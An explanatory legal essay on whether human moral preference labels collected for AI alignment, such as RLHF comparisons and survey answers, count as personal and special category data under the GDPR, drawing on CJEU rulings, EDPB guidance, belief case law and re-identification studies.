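# Whether Collecting Human Moral Preference Data for AI Alignment Triggers Sensitive Data Protections

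## What is moral preference data, and what does the law say about sensitive data?

Moral preference data is the record of people's judgments on what is right, acceptable or better. A person might compare two chatbot answers about abortion and mark the better one, answer a survey on whether a machine may lie to protect someone, or press a thumbs-down button under a reply that sounds preachy. AI developers collect these judgments for alignment, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) describes as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and with social, legal and ethical principles.

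In Europe, the same records may fall under one of the stricter parts of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs the use of information about identifiable people. The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveals someone's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. Views on euthanasia or immigration are at least closely related to such beliefs. Whether the prohibition covers a dataset depends a good deal on what the dataset contains and how the developer obtained it.

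### Training a model on human choices

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers collect preferences because nobody has managed to write human values down as a formula that a computer could optimise. People's choices stand in for that formula. Preferences are also fairly easy to collect, since most people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

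Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the book is named after, starts from a model that can already follow a user's question. Someone writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and an annotator picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. An annotator is anyone who gives such judgments, whether as a paid worker, a volunteer or a survey participant. Annotators don't have to think the answer they pick is correct, only that it is better than the other one.

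Many interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option, from early work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's annotators could also add notes and rate the whole conversation. For training, developers usually reduce the ratings to a binary signal of whether A or B won, but the notes and finer grades may stay in the files.

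The developer next trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, a 2025 paper on cheaper preference collection, gives the standard formula. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the reward model r assigns each answer a score, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

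Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that does not use a separate reward model. As *Preference Packing* (2026) explains, the developer trains the language model directly on the same comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the other, relative to a reference model.

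Both routes require a prompt, a pair of answers and a record of which answer the annotator preferred, but their formulas have no variable identifying the annotator. Developers have other reasons to keep information about annotators, such as paying them, spotting careless work or finding out whose values a model reflects.

An invented record on assisted dying shows what a file might contain:

| Field | Entry |
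|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | A-20417 |
| Prompt | Should a doctor be allowed to help a dying patient end their life? |
| Answer A | Yes, if the patient is of sound mind and has asked more than once. |
| Answer B | No. Doctors should relieve pain, and the law should protect people who feel they are a burden. |
| Choice | B, much better |
| Written reason | Life isn't ours to end. A makes it sound like cancelling a subscription. |
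| Country | Portugal |
| Religion | Catholic |

The religion field records a belief directly, and the written reason nearly does. The choice is harder to interpret, because this annotator may oppose assisted dying or may simply have found answer A glib. Buyl and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. Annotators will prefer different replies depending on whether they put accuracy, referral to a doctor or the patient's peace of mind first, but the choice alone does not record why they made it. However, the annotator identifier, a code that links all the labels from one person, connects the choice on assisted dying to that person's choices on abortion, migration or blasphemy. Several choices together can show a leaning that is unclear from one.

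### Where the judgments come from

Preference labels like the one above mostly come from paid work. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, often through vendors who recruit the annotators and deliver the data in weekly batches. One of the smaller contracts might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand, so the developer decides what the annotators judge even if it never learns their names. Some labels come from AI models instead, and outsiders do not know what share these make up for the latest systems. AI-generated labels fall outside the definition of moral preference data because they are not people's judgments.

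A chat log is a stored conversation between a user and a model, together with any rating the user gave. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two answers so the user can choose the better one. According to Lambert, some companies train future models on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models. The user came for help, not to supply moral judgments. Because no one wrote the questions in advance, what the log reveals depends on what the user happened to type.

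Survey and deliberation answers are the most direct of the three sources, because researchers or developers ask people what a model should do or which principles it should follow. Buyl and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew principles for a model from people outside the company. An organiser who wants to show that the participants resemble a wider population has good reason to ask for their age, country and perhaps religion, and so may end up with a stated religious belief recorded alongside every moral judgment.

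A developer can also get any of this data by buying or downloading a dataset that someone else collected. The GDPR applies whether an organisation collected the data from the people concerned or got it through someone else. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, calls these "first-party data" and "third-party data" respectively in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers AI models.

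### The GDPR's two layers

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An identification number or an online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, even without a name. Under recital 26, pseudonymised data also counts as personal data, because additional information could still link it to a person even though the direct identifiers have been removed. Properly anonymous information falls outside the regulation. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and deleting it.

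The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A developer that commissions labels to train its own model will normally be the controller. A vendor that handles the data on the developer's behalf is a processor, which has duties of its own. The labels may still be personal data when the developer sees only codes and the vendor keeps the list of names, though courts and regulators have discussed that arrangement at length.

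The first layer of rules applies to all personal data. Article 6(1) of the GDPR makes processing lawful only if at least one of six bases applies:

- the person has consented
- the processing is necessary for a contract with that person
- it is necessary to comply with a legal obligation
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests
- it is necessary for a public task
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, and the person's own interests and rights do not override them

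The second layer applies only to special category data. Article 9(1) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" a person's "political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs", race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. The idea is older than the GDPR. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1981 Council of Europe convention, which singled out data on political opinions and religion, among other things, and then to the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

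For moral preference data, the most important word in Article 9 is "revealing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, has extended the article to some data that implies a sensitive fact without stating it, so a dataset can fall under the ban even without a column headed "religion". However, Article 9 covers only the traits it lists. A moral judgment that reveals none of them falls outside the article, even if it is intimate or would be embarrassing if leaked.

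Article 9(2) lifts the ban in ten situations:

- (a) the person has given explicit consent for specified purposes, unless EU or national law rules that out
- (b) employment, social security or social protection law requires the processing
- (c) someone's vital interests are at stake and the person cannot consent
- (d) a non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim processes data on its own members and regular contacts
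- (e) the person has manifestly made the data public
- (f) legal claims or the work of courts require it
- (g) a substantial public interest requires it, on the basis of EU or national law
- (h) health or social care requires it
- (i) public health requires it
- (j) archiving in the public interest, research or statistics require it, on the basis of EU or national law and with safeguards

Rijo observes that most of these were written with hospitals, employers and public authorities in mind, and few of them look promising for an AI developer. Explicit consent and the research exemption in point (j) are the obvious candidates. A church or humanist association that wants to poll its members on how a chatbot should talk about death might try to rely on point (d), but it would need the members' consent to disclose their answers outside the organisation, including to a developer.

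### Why legitimate interest is not enough

Companies that train AI models often rely on legitimate interest. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that lawyers have disputed whether they may. The EDPB accepts that they can, but the controller has to identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, show that the processing is necessary for it and that no less intrusive way exists, and then weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The board gives developing a conversational agent as one example of an interest that may qualify. A developer of preference datasets could probably write a respectable assessment along these lines, because it wants its model to handle ethical questions well, needs human comparisons for that, and can leave out the names.

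If the labels reveal beliefs, that assessment is not enough, because Article 9(2) has no exception for legitimate interests. It also has no general exception for contracts, so a paid annotator's contract will not lift the ban, even though it may be a natural basis under Article 6.

The CJEU held on 21 December 2023, in case C-667/21, that processing sensitive data requires both a legal basis under Article 6 and an applicable exception under Article 9, as the National Law Review reported. The case was brought by an employee of a German medical service, which assessed people's fitness for work on behalf of a health insurer, over a report the service drew up about him. The EDPB takes the same position on AI, citing the report of its own ChatGPT taskforce. However, the board's opinion expressly leaves special category data out of its analysis, so a developer cannot treat the board's fairly open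 attitude to legitimate interest as clearance for data that reveals beliefs.

The Digital Omnibus, a reform of the GDPR and related laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, might make the first layer easier to satisfy. The EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen describes a new article in it that would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest under Article 6 when they build and run AI systems. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the GDPR applies as it stands until the institutions agree on a text.

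Under Article 83(5) of the GDPR, a breach of Article 6 or Article 9 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Regulators must keep each fine proportionate, and the kind of data involved is one of the factors they weigh. People can also demand that the controller erase data it processed unlawfully.

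Unlawful training may also affect the developer's later use of the model. If personal data from that training remains in the model, the EDPB wants regulators to judge case by case how far the breach undermines that use. If the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the board thinks the breach should not affect later use.

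## Is a preference label personal data about the annotator?

Article 9 protects only personal data, so it does not cover a label that is not personal data, even if the label plainly reveals someone's religion. Personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Annotator A-20417's choice on assisted dying fairly clearly relates to that annotator. Whether the annotator is identifiable depends on who holds the label and what other information they can obtain.

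### Whose opinion a label records

The CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) concerned an Irish trainee accountant who failed the same open-book exam four times and asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner considered that exam scripts are not generally personal data. The CJEU disagreed, holding that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. Nowak's answers showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute collected them to judge him, and the result could decide whether he entered the profession.

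A preference label is more like the examiner's comments on the script. The court found that these comments related to the examiner as well as to Nowak, whose work they assessed, so the same information can be personal data about several people. Like the examiner, an annotator reads an answer and records a judgment on it, but the answer usually comes from a model, which has no data protection rights. The court also found that the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data. By analogy, a prompt and two model answers are probably not the annotator's personal data, although an annotator who asked for a copy of their data would need the prompt and answers to make sense of a label like "B, much better".

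The CJEU made the link between an opinion and its author almost automatic in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB, 2025). The case arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters that it might do so. After five complaints, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them.

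The EU's General Court annulled that decision, partly because the supervisor had not examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments. The CJEU reversed the General Court on this point. It held that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are therefore "necessarily closely linked to that person", so the supervisor did not need to analyse the comments further. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU reads that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

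A developer could object that a label records the developer's instructions more than the annotator's opinion. An annotator told to mark down any answer that takes sides on assisted dying may choose B while privately preferring A. Nobody disputed that the comments in EDPS v SRB were personal views, so the court did not have to consider opinions given under instruction. However, the court in Nowak treated an examiner's comments as the examiner's own assessment, even though examiners also tend to mark to standards that other people set. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would in any case cover the instructed choice, because they count a description of someone's actions as information about that person. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

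A better objection comes from Nowak itself, where the CJEU contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which seeks information independent of the person answering. Developers, too, mostly want to know which answer is better and have little interest in A-20417. But that contrast concerned the purpose of collecting the answers, and the court confirmed in EDPS v SRB that content alone can be enough. Some labels would also meet the purpose and effect tests. A platform that compares annotators' choices to decide who gets more work is using the labels to evaluate them, and the result affects their income.

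### What a code does and does not hide

Only replacing the names in a dataset with codes usually makes it pseudonymised, though organisations often call it anonymous. Data is anonymous only if the people in it are not identifiable by means that anyone relevant is reasonably likely to use.

The SRB took care to keep the comments separate from their authors' identities. Shareholders and creditors proved their identity in a registration phase and commented later through an online form. The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could not see the registration data, and neither could Deloitte. Only the SRB could link a comment to its author.

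The CJEU held that the comments were personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte, if Deloitte could neither undo the SRB's safeguards nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking against other information. It rejected the EDPS's argument that the comments were personal data for everyone as long as the connecting information existed somewhere. The court did not decide whether Deloitte could identify the commenters, because the dispute concerned the SRB's duty to inform people of who would receive their data, and that duty depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments. The court sent an unresolved argument back to the General Court, and dig.watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court* reports that both parties later withdrew the case. The withdrawal leaves the CJEU's interpretation in place.

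The SRB gave every comment its own code, whereas an annotator identifier in a preference dataset links all of one person's choices. Choosing one answer from each of twenty pairs can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Moral views cluster, so annotators won't be spread evenly over these patterns, but if a few hundred people judged the same twenty pairs, many would probably have a pattern that nobody else shares.

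Even if a unique record contains no name, someone with another source of information may be able to match the two. The EDPB therefore proposes to check whether a dataset contains unique records, whether anyone can link those records to other information about the same person, and whether the data allows specific and meaningful inferences about an individual. If the answer to all three is no, the dataset is safely anonymous. If any answer is yes, the next step is to examine more closely who could identify people and how. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

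### The platform and the developer

The platform that pays annotator A-20417 has the annotator's name and probably their bank details. The label is therefore personal data for the platform, and it remains so after the name is removed from an exported file, as long as the payment records exist. This is true even if the employee checking the labels sees only codes. In Nowak, the CJEU considered it irrelevant whether the examiner could identify the candidate, because the institute could easily do so from the number on the exam script.

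A developer that commissioned the labels receives a coded file, as Deloitte did, but the comparison is weak because the roles are reversed. Deloitte was a contractor for the SRB, which decided to collect the comments and kept the means of identification. The developer also decides what to collect, but its contractor, the platform, keeps the names. The EDPB accepts that an organisation's means of identifying someone can include those available through a third party. If the developer can ask the platform to trace a batch of bad labels to a particular worker, the labels are very likely personal data in the developer's hands too.

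A contract can forbid the developer to ask for names, but the EDPB does not treat this as equivalent to a legal ban, since the parties can revise or ignore the contract. It accepts such clauses only as a complement to technical measures. It also cites an earlier CJEU judgment under which an organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing can be a joint controller even without access to the data.

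The Deloitte comparison works better for a developer that buys an existing dataset from an independent company and has no way to obtain the names. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a hospital sends coded excerpts from patient records to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the data is personal for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients. A developer that buys a dataset this way might reasonably conclude that a choice linked only to a random code is anonymous for it. That conclusion is harder to defend if the file also gives the annotator's country, religion and written reasons.

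How the developer uses the code can also matter. For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without a name. In one of its examples, people are identifiable to an advertising company that knows them only by pseudonyms derived from their devices, because the company uses these to profile them and choose their adverts. A developer that uses annotator identifiers to decide who to invite to the next project is doing something similar. A developer that uses them only to stop a few prolific annotators from dominating the training set has a stronger argument that it isn't treating anyone differently.

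Annotators are entitled to know, when their labels are collected, who may receive them, whether or not the labels are personal data for the developer. The CJEU held that the duty to tell them applies even if the recipient will not be able to identify anyone. The organisation that collects the labels therefore cannot leave the developer out of its privacy notice just because it sends codes instead of names.

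### Publishing the dataset

Once the developer puts the dataset online, it has to consider what any reader could do with it. The EDPB lists investigative journalists, colleagues, unethical companies and cybercriminals among the people the developer may need to consider, depending on the circumstances. Download terms that prohibit re-identification are contractual, so they carry limited weight. If some annotators remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the developer handles their data separately from the rest.

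A developer that cannot identify any of its annotators may still be publishing personal data when it releases their labels. Under EDPS v SRB, if an organisation passes coded data to recipients who can identify the people it came from, the data is personal data for those recipients and, indirectly, for the organisation.

A file of choices with no annotator identifiers, written reasons or background information could well be anonymous, but files that include any of these details are harder to treat that way. The EDPB thinks that answers to an opinion survey may be unlinkable if, among other things, they lack demographic details that someone could trace to an individual.

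*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested a dataset of that richer kind. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. The company had redacted certain details. Li used a language model to search the 125 interviews with scientists for mentions of published work and found them in 24. A second model with web search then looked for publications that matched the projects described and rated its confidence in each match. Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches at the highest confidence level, then checked the matches at that level by hand.

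Seven interviews had a match at that level, and Li accepted six of them, a quarter of the 24 interviews and just under 5% of all the scientists. Some of the matched works were theses or dissertations, whose single author had to be the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those people. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent does not make the transcripts anonymous, though it may make publishing them lawful.

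Six people is a small number, and nobody outside Anthropic had a list of names to check them against. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. To measure accuracy, they generated 822 artificial interviews about real people whose identities they knew. The five best model configurations correctly named between 47.0% and 48.3% of these people. In a sample of interviews that the models could identify, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after names and other named entities were masked. The people were easy to identify because all of them had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves, and Wen and Li caution against reading the figures as the risk for the general population.

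The CJEU disregards a means of identification if using it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour, and four minutes and fifty cents is hard to call disproportionate. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce that effort further. It also warns that anonymous data can become personal again as techniques improve, which is a problem for a dataset that thousands of people may already have downloaded.

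Neither study tested preference labels, and a click contains much less searchable information than a long interview about someone's research. A written reason such as "Life isn't ours to end" would do little to identify an annotator, but one that mentions the hospice they founded or the parliamentary committee they spoke to might. If it does, the annotator identifier links their name to every other choice they made, including those they didn't explain.

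Choices without text can also identify people. Wen and Li cite the Netflix Prize dataset, whose film ratings researchers linked to public ratings on the film site IMDb. The method relied on people rating films similarly on both sites. Annotators seldom publish their verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, so the same attack would usually have less public data to match against. It might still work on someone who often posts about abortion or immigration under their own name, because those posts are likely to correlate with their labels.

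### Inside the reward model

Training turns the labels into the numerical parameters of the reward model, which has no row for annotator A-20417. The standard formula has no variable for the annotator either, so the model estimates what people like those in the dataset tend to prefer. The EDPB illustrates this kind of information with the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which someone might guess that Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but the general statement is not, because the guess does not depend on anything Connor said.

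The EDPB suggests a comparison to use when it is hard to trace how someone reached an inference. For a reward model, this would mean training one model on all the labels and another on all except those from annotator A-20417, then trying to infer A-20417's view on assisted dying from each. If the inference works equally well with both, it rests on patterns in the wider population. If it works only with the first model, that model contains information about A-20417.

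When a reward model is trained on labels from thousands of annotators, removing one annotator's data will usually change the model little, so an ordinary reward model is probably anonymous with respect to them. That is less certain if the panel was small or if one person supplied most of the labels on a rare subject. An attacker may also be able to infer that a person's data was in the training set. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset that reveals who belongs to a rowing club. If a reward model were trained on the choices of a church's members, the same inference would reveal an annotator's religion.

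A developer can also build a reward model that takes the annotator's identifier as an input. Its score, r(x, y, a), where a is the annotator, predicts what that person would prefer. Anyone who can link the identifier to a person can obtain personal data from the model.

Even if the finished model is anonymous, the developer had to process the labels to train it. The EDPB says that turning personal data into anonymous data itself requires a legal basis under Article 6 and, for special category data, an exception under Article 9. Deleting the labels after training reduces the risk to annotators, but the developer still needs an exception for the period when it holds and uses them.

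### The definition the Commission wanted to change

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed defining personal data from the holder's point of view. *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* quotes the proposed text, under which an organisation would not have to treat information as personal data if it had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person it concerned. That largely follows EDPS v SRB. But the Commission added that information would not become personal for its holder merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. Under existing case law, giving the data to such a recipient does make it personal for the holder. The addition would have helped a developer that wanted to publish coded labels, because it could have ignored whether readers might identify the annotators when deciding if the GDPR applied to its own file.

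*Digital Omnibus on GDPR* goes too far in warning that companies could escape the rules simply by claiming not to know who someone is, because the proposal kept an objective test that a regulator could apply. It also says that under current law, coded data is personal for everyone as long as anyone can identify the people in it, but the CJEU rejected that position. But it is right that a narrower definition of personal data would also narrow Article 9, because data that is not personal for a company cannot be special category data for it.

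The member states opposed the change, and their October 2026 negotiating position keeps the existing definition. White reports that they added text on standards for pseudonymisation instead. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had said that the Commission's wording "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The law professor Douwe Korff also thinks it was right to drop the new definition. But he warns that attempts to revive it continue, according to Lawgent's summary of his paper, *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

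## Is a moral judgment a philosophical belief or a political opinion?

The GDPR restricts data that reveals "political opinions" or "religious or philosophical beliefs", but it defines neither term. The legal meaning of "philosophical belief" is almost certainly narrower than the everyday one, which might include any moral judgment because moral philosophy is a branch of philosophy. To decide how much narrower, a court could compare the GDPR's wording in other languages and borrow from case law on freedom of belief and on discrimination at work. The judges in those cases were not considering datasets, so their rulings fit the problem imperfectly.

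### The wording

Every language version of an EU regulation has equal authority, and the CJEU compares them when a term is unclear. The German version of the GDPR uses "weltanschauliche Überzeugungen", convictions that belong to a *Weltanschauung*, or overall view of the world. The French version uses "convictions". Both sound weightier than the English "beliefs", which can mean anything from a religious faith to a casual guess.

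The English text uses the word "opinions" for politics, and people can hold an opinion lightly or for bad reasons. A view that is too slight to be a philosophical belief might therefore still fall under the ban if its subject is political. Since the ban is the same for both terms, a developer needs to know only whether a label falls under either term.

The GDPR's translations cannot show how weighty a conviction has to be. When language versions differ, the CJEU looks to the rule's purpose. Under Recital 51, sensitive data needs special protection because its use could create significant risks to people's fundamental rights. Those risks don't depend on whether someone has thought their position through.

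### Freedom of belief

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with this question for decades. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU court, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion in the same way as the Convention. The Convention's guarantee is also in an Article 9.

The usual test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Campbell and Cosans v. the United Kingdom* (1982). Two Scottish mothers objected to state schools punishing children by striking their palms with a leather strap. One school had suspended Jeffrey Cosans for refusing this punishment. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education, and the British government argued that views on school discipline were not convictions of that kind.

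The court disagreed. It held that a conviction is more than an opinion or idea and must "attain a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A philosophical conviction need not be a complete system of thought, but a view on a trivial matter is not enough. The court found that the mothers' view qualified because, unlike opinions about other methods of discipline, it concerned the physical integrity of the person.

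Wolff (2023), in *Cogency, Seriousness, Cohesion, and Importance*, observes that the European Court of Human Rights has seemed hesitant to explain these four terms any further. The outcomes of its cases are more informative. The court's *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), which its registry prepared and which does not bind the judges, lists convictions that the Convention's institutions have accepted, including pacifism, attachment to secularism, opposition to abortion and the belief that marriage is a lifelong union between a man and a woman. Several of these concern a single issue. Pastafarianism, a parody religion, failed the test.

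Assisted dying is harder to classify. According to JUSTICE's *Article 9*, an explainer from a British law reform charity, a belief about assisted suicide is not protected. The Strasbourg guide cites the 2002 case of Diane Pretty for the principle that not every opinion or conviction qualifies. Pretty was terminally ill and wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband for helping her die. It is difficult to see why opposition to abortion should be a philosophical conviction if a view on assisted suicide is not. Part of the explanation may be that Pretty wanted permission for an act, and according to the guide, the Convention does not protect every act that a belief inspires.

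The most recent addition is veganism. In *G.K. and A.S. v. Switzerland* (2026), a prisoner awaiting trial and a psychiatric patient complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they could not get fully vegan meals. The former European Commission of Human Rights had accepted veganism as a belief in 1993, but the court itself had previously protected only religious diets (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The judges considered how sincere and consistent the two men were. The patient had been vegan for 16 years and had explained his objections to the egg and dairy industries in a handwritten letter.

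A preference label seldom comes with evidence like that. The Strasbourg cases also concern what a state must allow or provide. A prisoner who asks for different food is asking others to go to some trouble, so it is reasonable to check that the belief is serious. An annotator makes no such request. The danger is that an employer or a government learns of the annotator's belief and holds it against them, which can happen even if the belief is neither cogent nor cohesive.

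### Discrimination at work

British employment law turned the Strasbourg test into a checklist. In *Grainger Plc and Others v Nicholson*, decided in 2009, an employee claimed that his company had dismissed him because of his belief in a moral duty to help avoid catastrophic climate change. The company said it had made him redundant. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify for protection if it met five conditions:

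- the person genuinely holds it
- it is a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the information currently available
- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
- it reaches the level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance required in *Campbell and Cosans*
- it is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with the fundamental rights of others

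The second condition draws on the case of a magistrate named McClintock, who declined to hear cases in which he might have to decide whether a same-sex couple should adopt a child. He lost his claim because he had found the evidence for such adoptions unconvincing rather than rejecting them in principle, and he accepted that further research might change that assessment. Another magistrate could have refused the same cases out of religious conviction. Similarly, a preference label often doesn't show whether the person who gave it was acting on a conviction or on their view of the current evidence.

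*Grainger* is a British ruling, so it does not bind the CJEU, and some of its conditions suit data protection badly. A tribunal can cross-examine a claimant to test whether a belief is genuine, but a developer who has only a dataset cannot question the people in it. The fifth condition fits even worse. Mr Justice Burton, who decided the case, thought it would exclude racist or homophobic philosophies, which makes sense when the issue is whom an employer may dismiss. In data protection, it would deny Article 9 protection to people with widely despised views, although exposure could be especially dangerous for them.

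The CJEU has interpreted "religion or belief" in the EU directive on equal treatment at work, which the British rules in *Grainger* implemented. In *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), a Muslim woman applied for an unpaid internship at a Belgian social housing company that banned all visible signs of religious, philosophical or political belief. She refused to take off her headscarf at work, and the company did not take her on. The court held that religion and belief form a single ground of discrimination, which covers philosophical and spiritual belief. Political and trade union beliefs fall outside the directive, as do "artistic, sporting, aesthetic or other beliefs or preferences".

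The exclusion of politics in *L.F. v SCRL* does not carry over to the GDPR, which lists political opinions and trade union membership. The exclusion of other preferences carries over better, because the list in Article 9 is closed too. The EU Charter prohibits discrimination based on "political or any other opinion", but the GDPR has no equivalent of "any other opinion". A moral opinion that is neither political nor philosophical could therefore fall under the Charter's ban on discrimination and still be ordinary personal data. *L.F. v SCRL* does not help determine when a belief becomes philosophical, because nobody doubted that the headscarf was religious.

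### A settled worldview or a single stance

The term "philosophical belief" could cover only settled worldviews such as humanism or Marxism, or it could also cover any stance that expresses one. Lawyers have argued over much the same question in equality law, and a court applying the GDPR would have to adapt their arguments.

John Bowers, who represented the employer in *Grainger*, argued that a protected belief had to belong to a system of beliefs and could not be a one-off, according to the judgment as reproduced in Crealectics' *The Need to Mitigate Climate Change* (2021). He pointed to Dutch equality law, where the term *levensovertuiging*, or philosophy of life, covers a coherent set of ideas about fundamental aspects of human existence but not general views about society. The German wording of the GDPR supports a similarly narrow reading. The best argument for this reading is practical.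 People express moral views about almost everything, and if each view were special category data, a supermarket might need an Article 9 exception to keep a complaint about battery eggs.

Burton rejected Bowers's argument. He noted that pacifism and vegetarianism don't govern the whole of a person's life either, and concluded that a philosophical belief doesn't have to amount to an "-ism". He also thought a belief could be both political and philosophical. Supporting a party would not be enough, but socialism or free-market capitalism might qualify. Dinah Rose, who represented the employee, cited a Canadian judge who would have extended freedom of conscience to conscientiously held beliefs grounded in "a secular morality".

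The CJEU would probably come closer to the broad reading, at least on weighty subjects. Someone who wants to punish opponents of abortion does not need to know the rest of their philosophy. The Strasbourg institutions have accepted single-issue convictions for decades, and the test in *Campbell and Cosans* still excludes trivial ones, which answers much of the worry about supermarkets. The narrow reading might also make less difference than it seems, because even under it, the ban could cover a single stance if someone can deduce a worldview from it.

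"Political opinion" is similarly unclear, because "political" can be read narrowly or broadly. A narrow reading would cover support for a party, candidate or ideology, while a broad one would add any view on what the law or the government should do. Annotator A-20417 answered a prompt about what doctors should be allowed to do in assisted dying. That is a question about the law, so the broad reading would probably make the answer a political opinion, whether or not it is also a philosophical belief.

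### When the label follows a rulebook

All of this assumes that annotators give their own views, which many projects try to prevent. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and their disagreement is treated as information, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a view that the developer has set out in guidelines, so disagreement means either that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need revision.

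Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20 and asking them all to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group was told to apply criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

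When people with different views give nearly the same labels, a label reveals little about the person who gave it. It may still be personal data, but it need not reveal a belief. The experiment covered only hate speech and did not test what anyone could deduce about the annotators. Still, the control group disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. This should worry developers, because one that asks for the more "harmless" answer and adds a sentence on what harmless means has probably collected personal opinions.

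Alignment projects have used both approaches. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) classifies early work at Anthropic as descriptive, because the company largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It classifies OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT reviewers, which gave detailed instructions on political bias and controversial topics, as prescriptive. Google's LaMDA chatbot was mostly prescriptive too. Google gave its annotators definitions of safety based on company principles, but also told them to use their common sense, which let them apply some of their own views.

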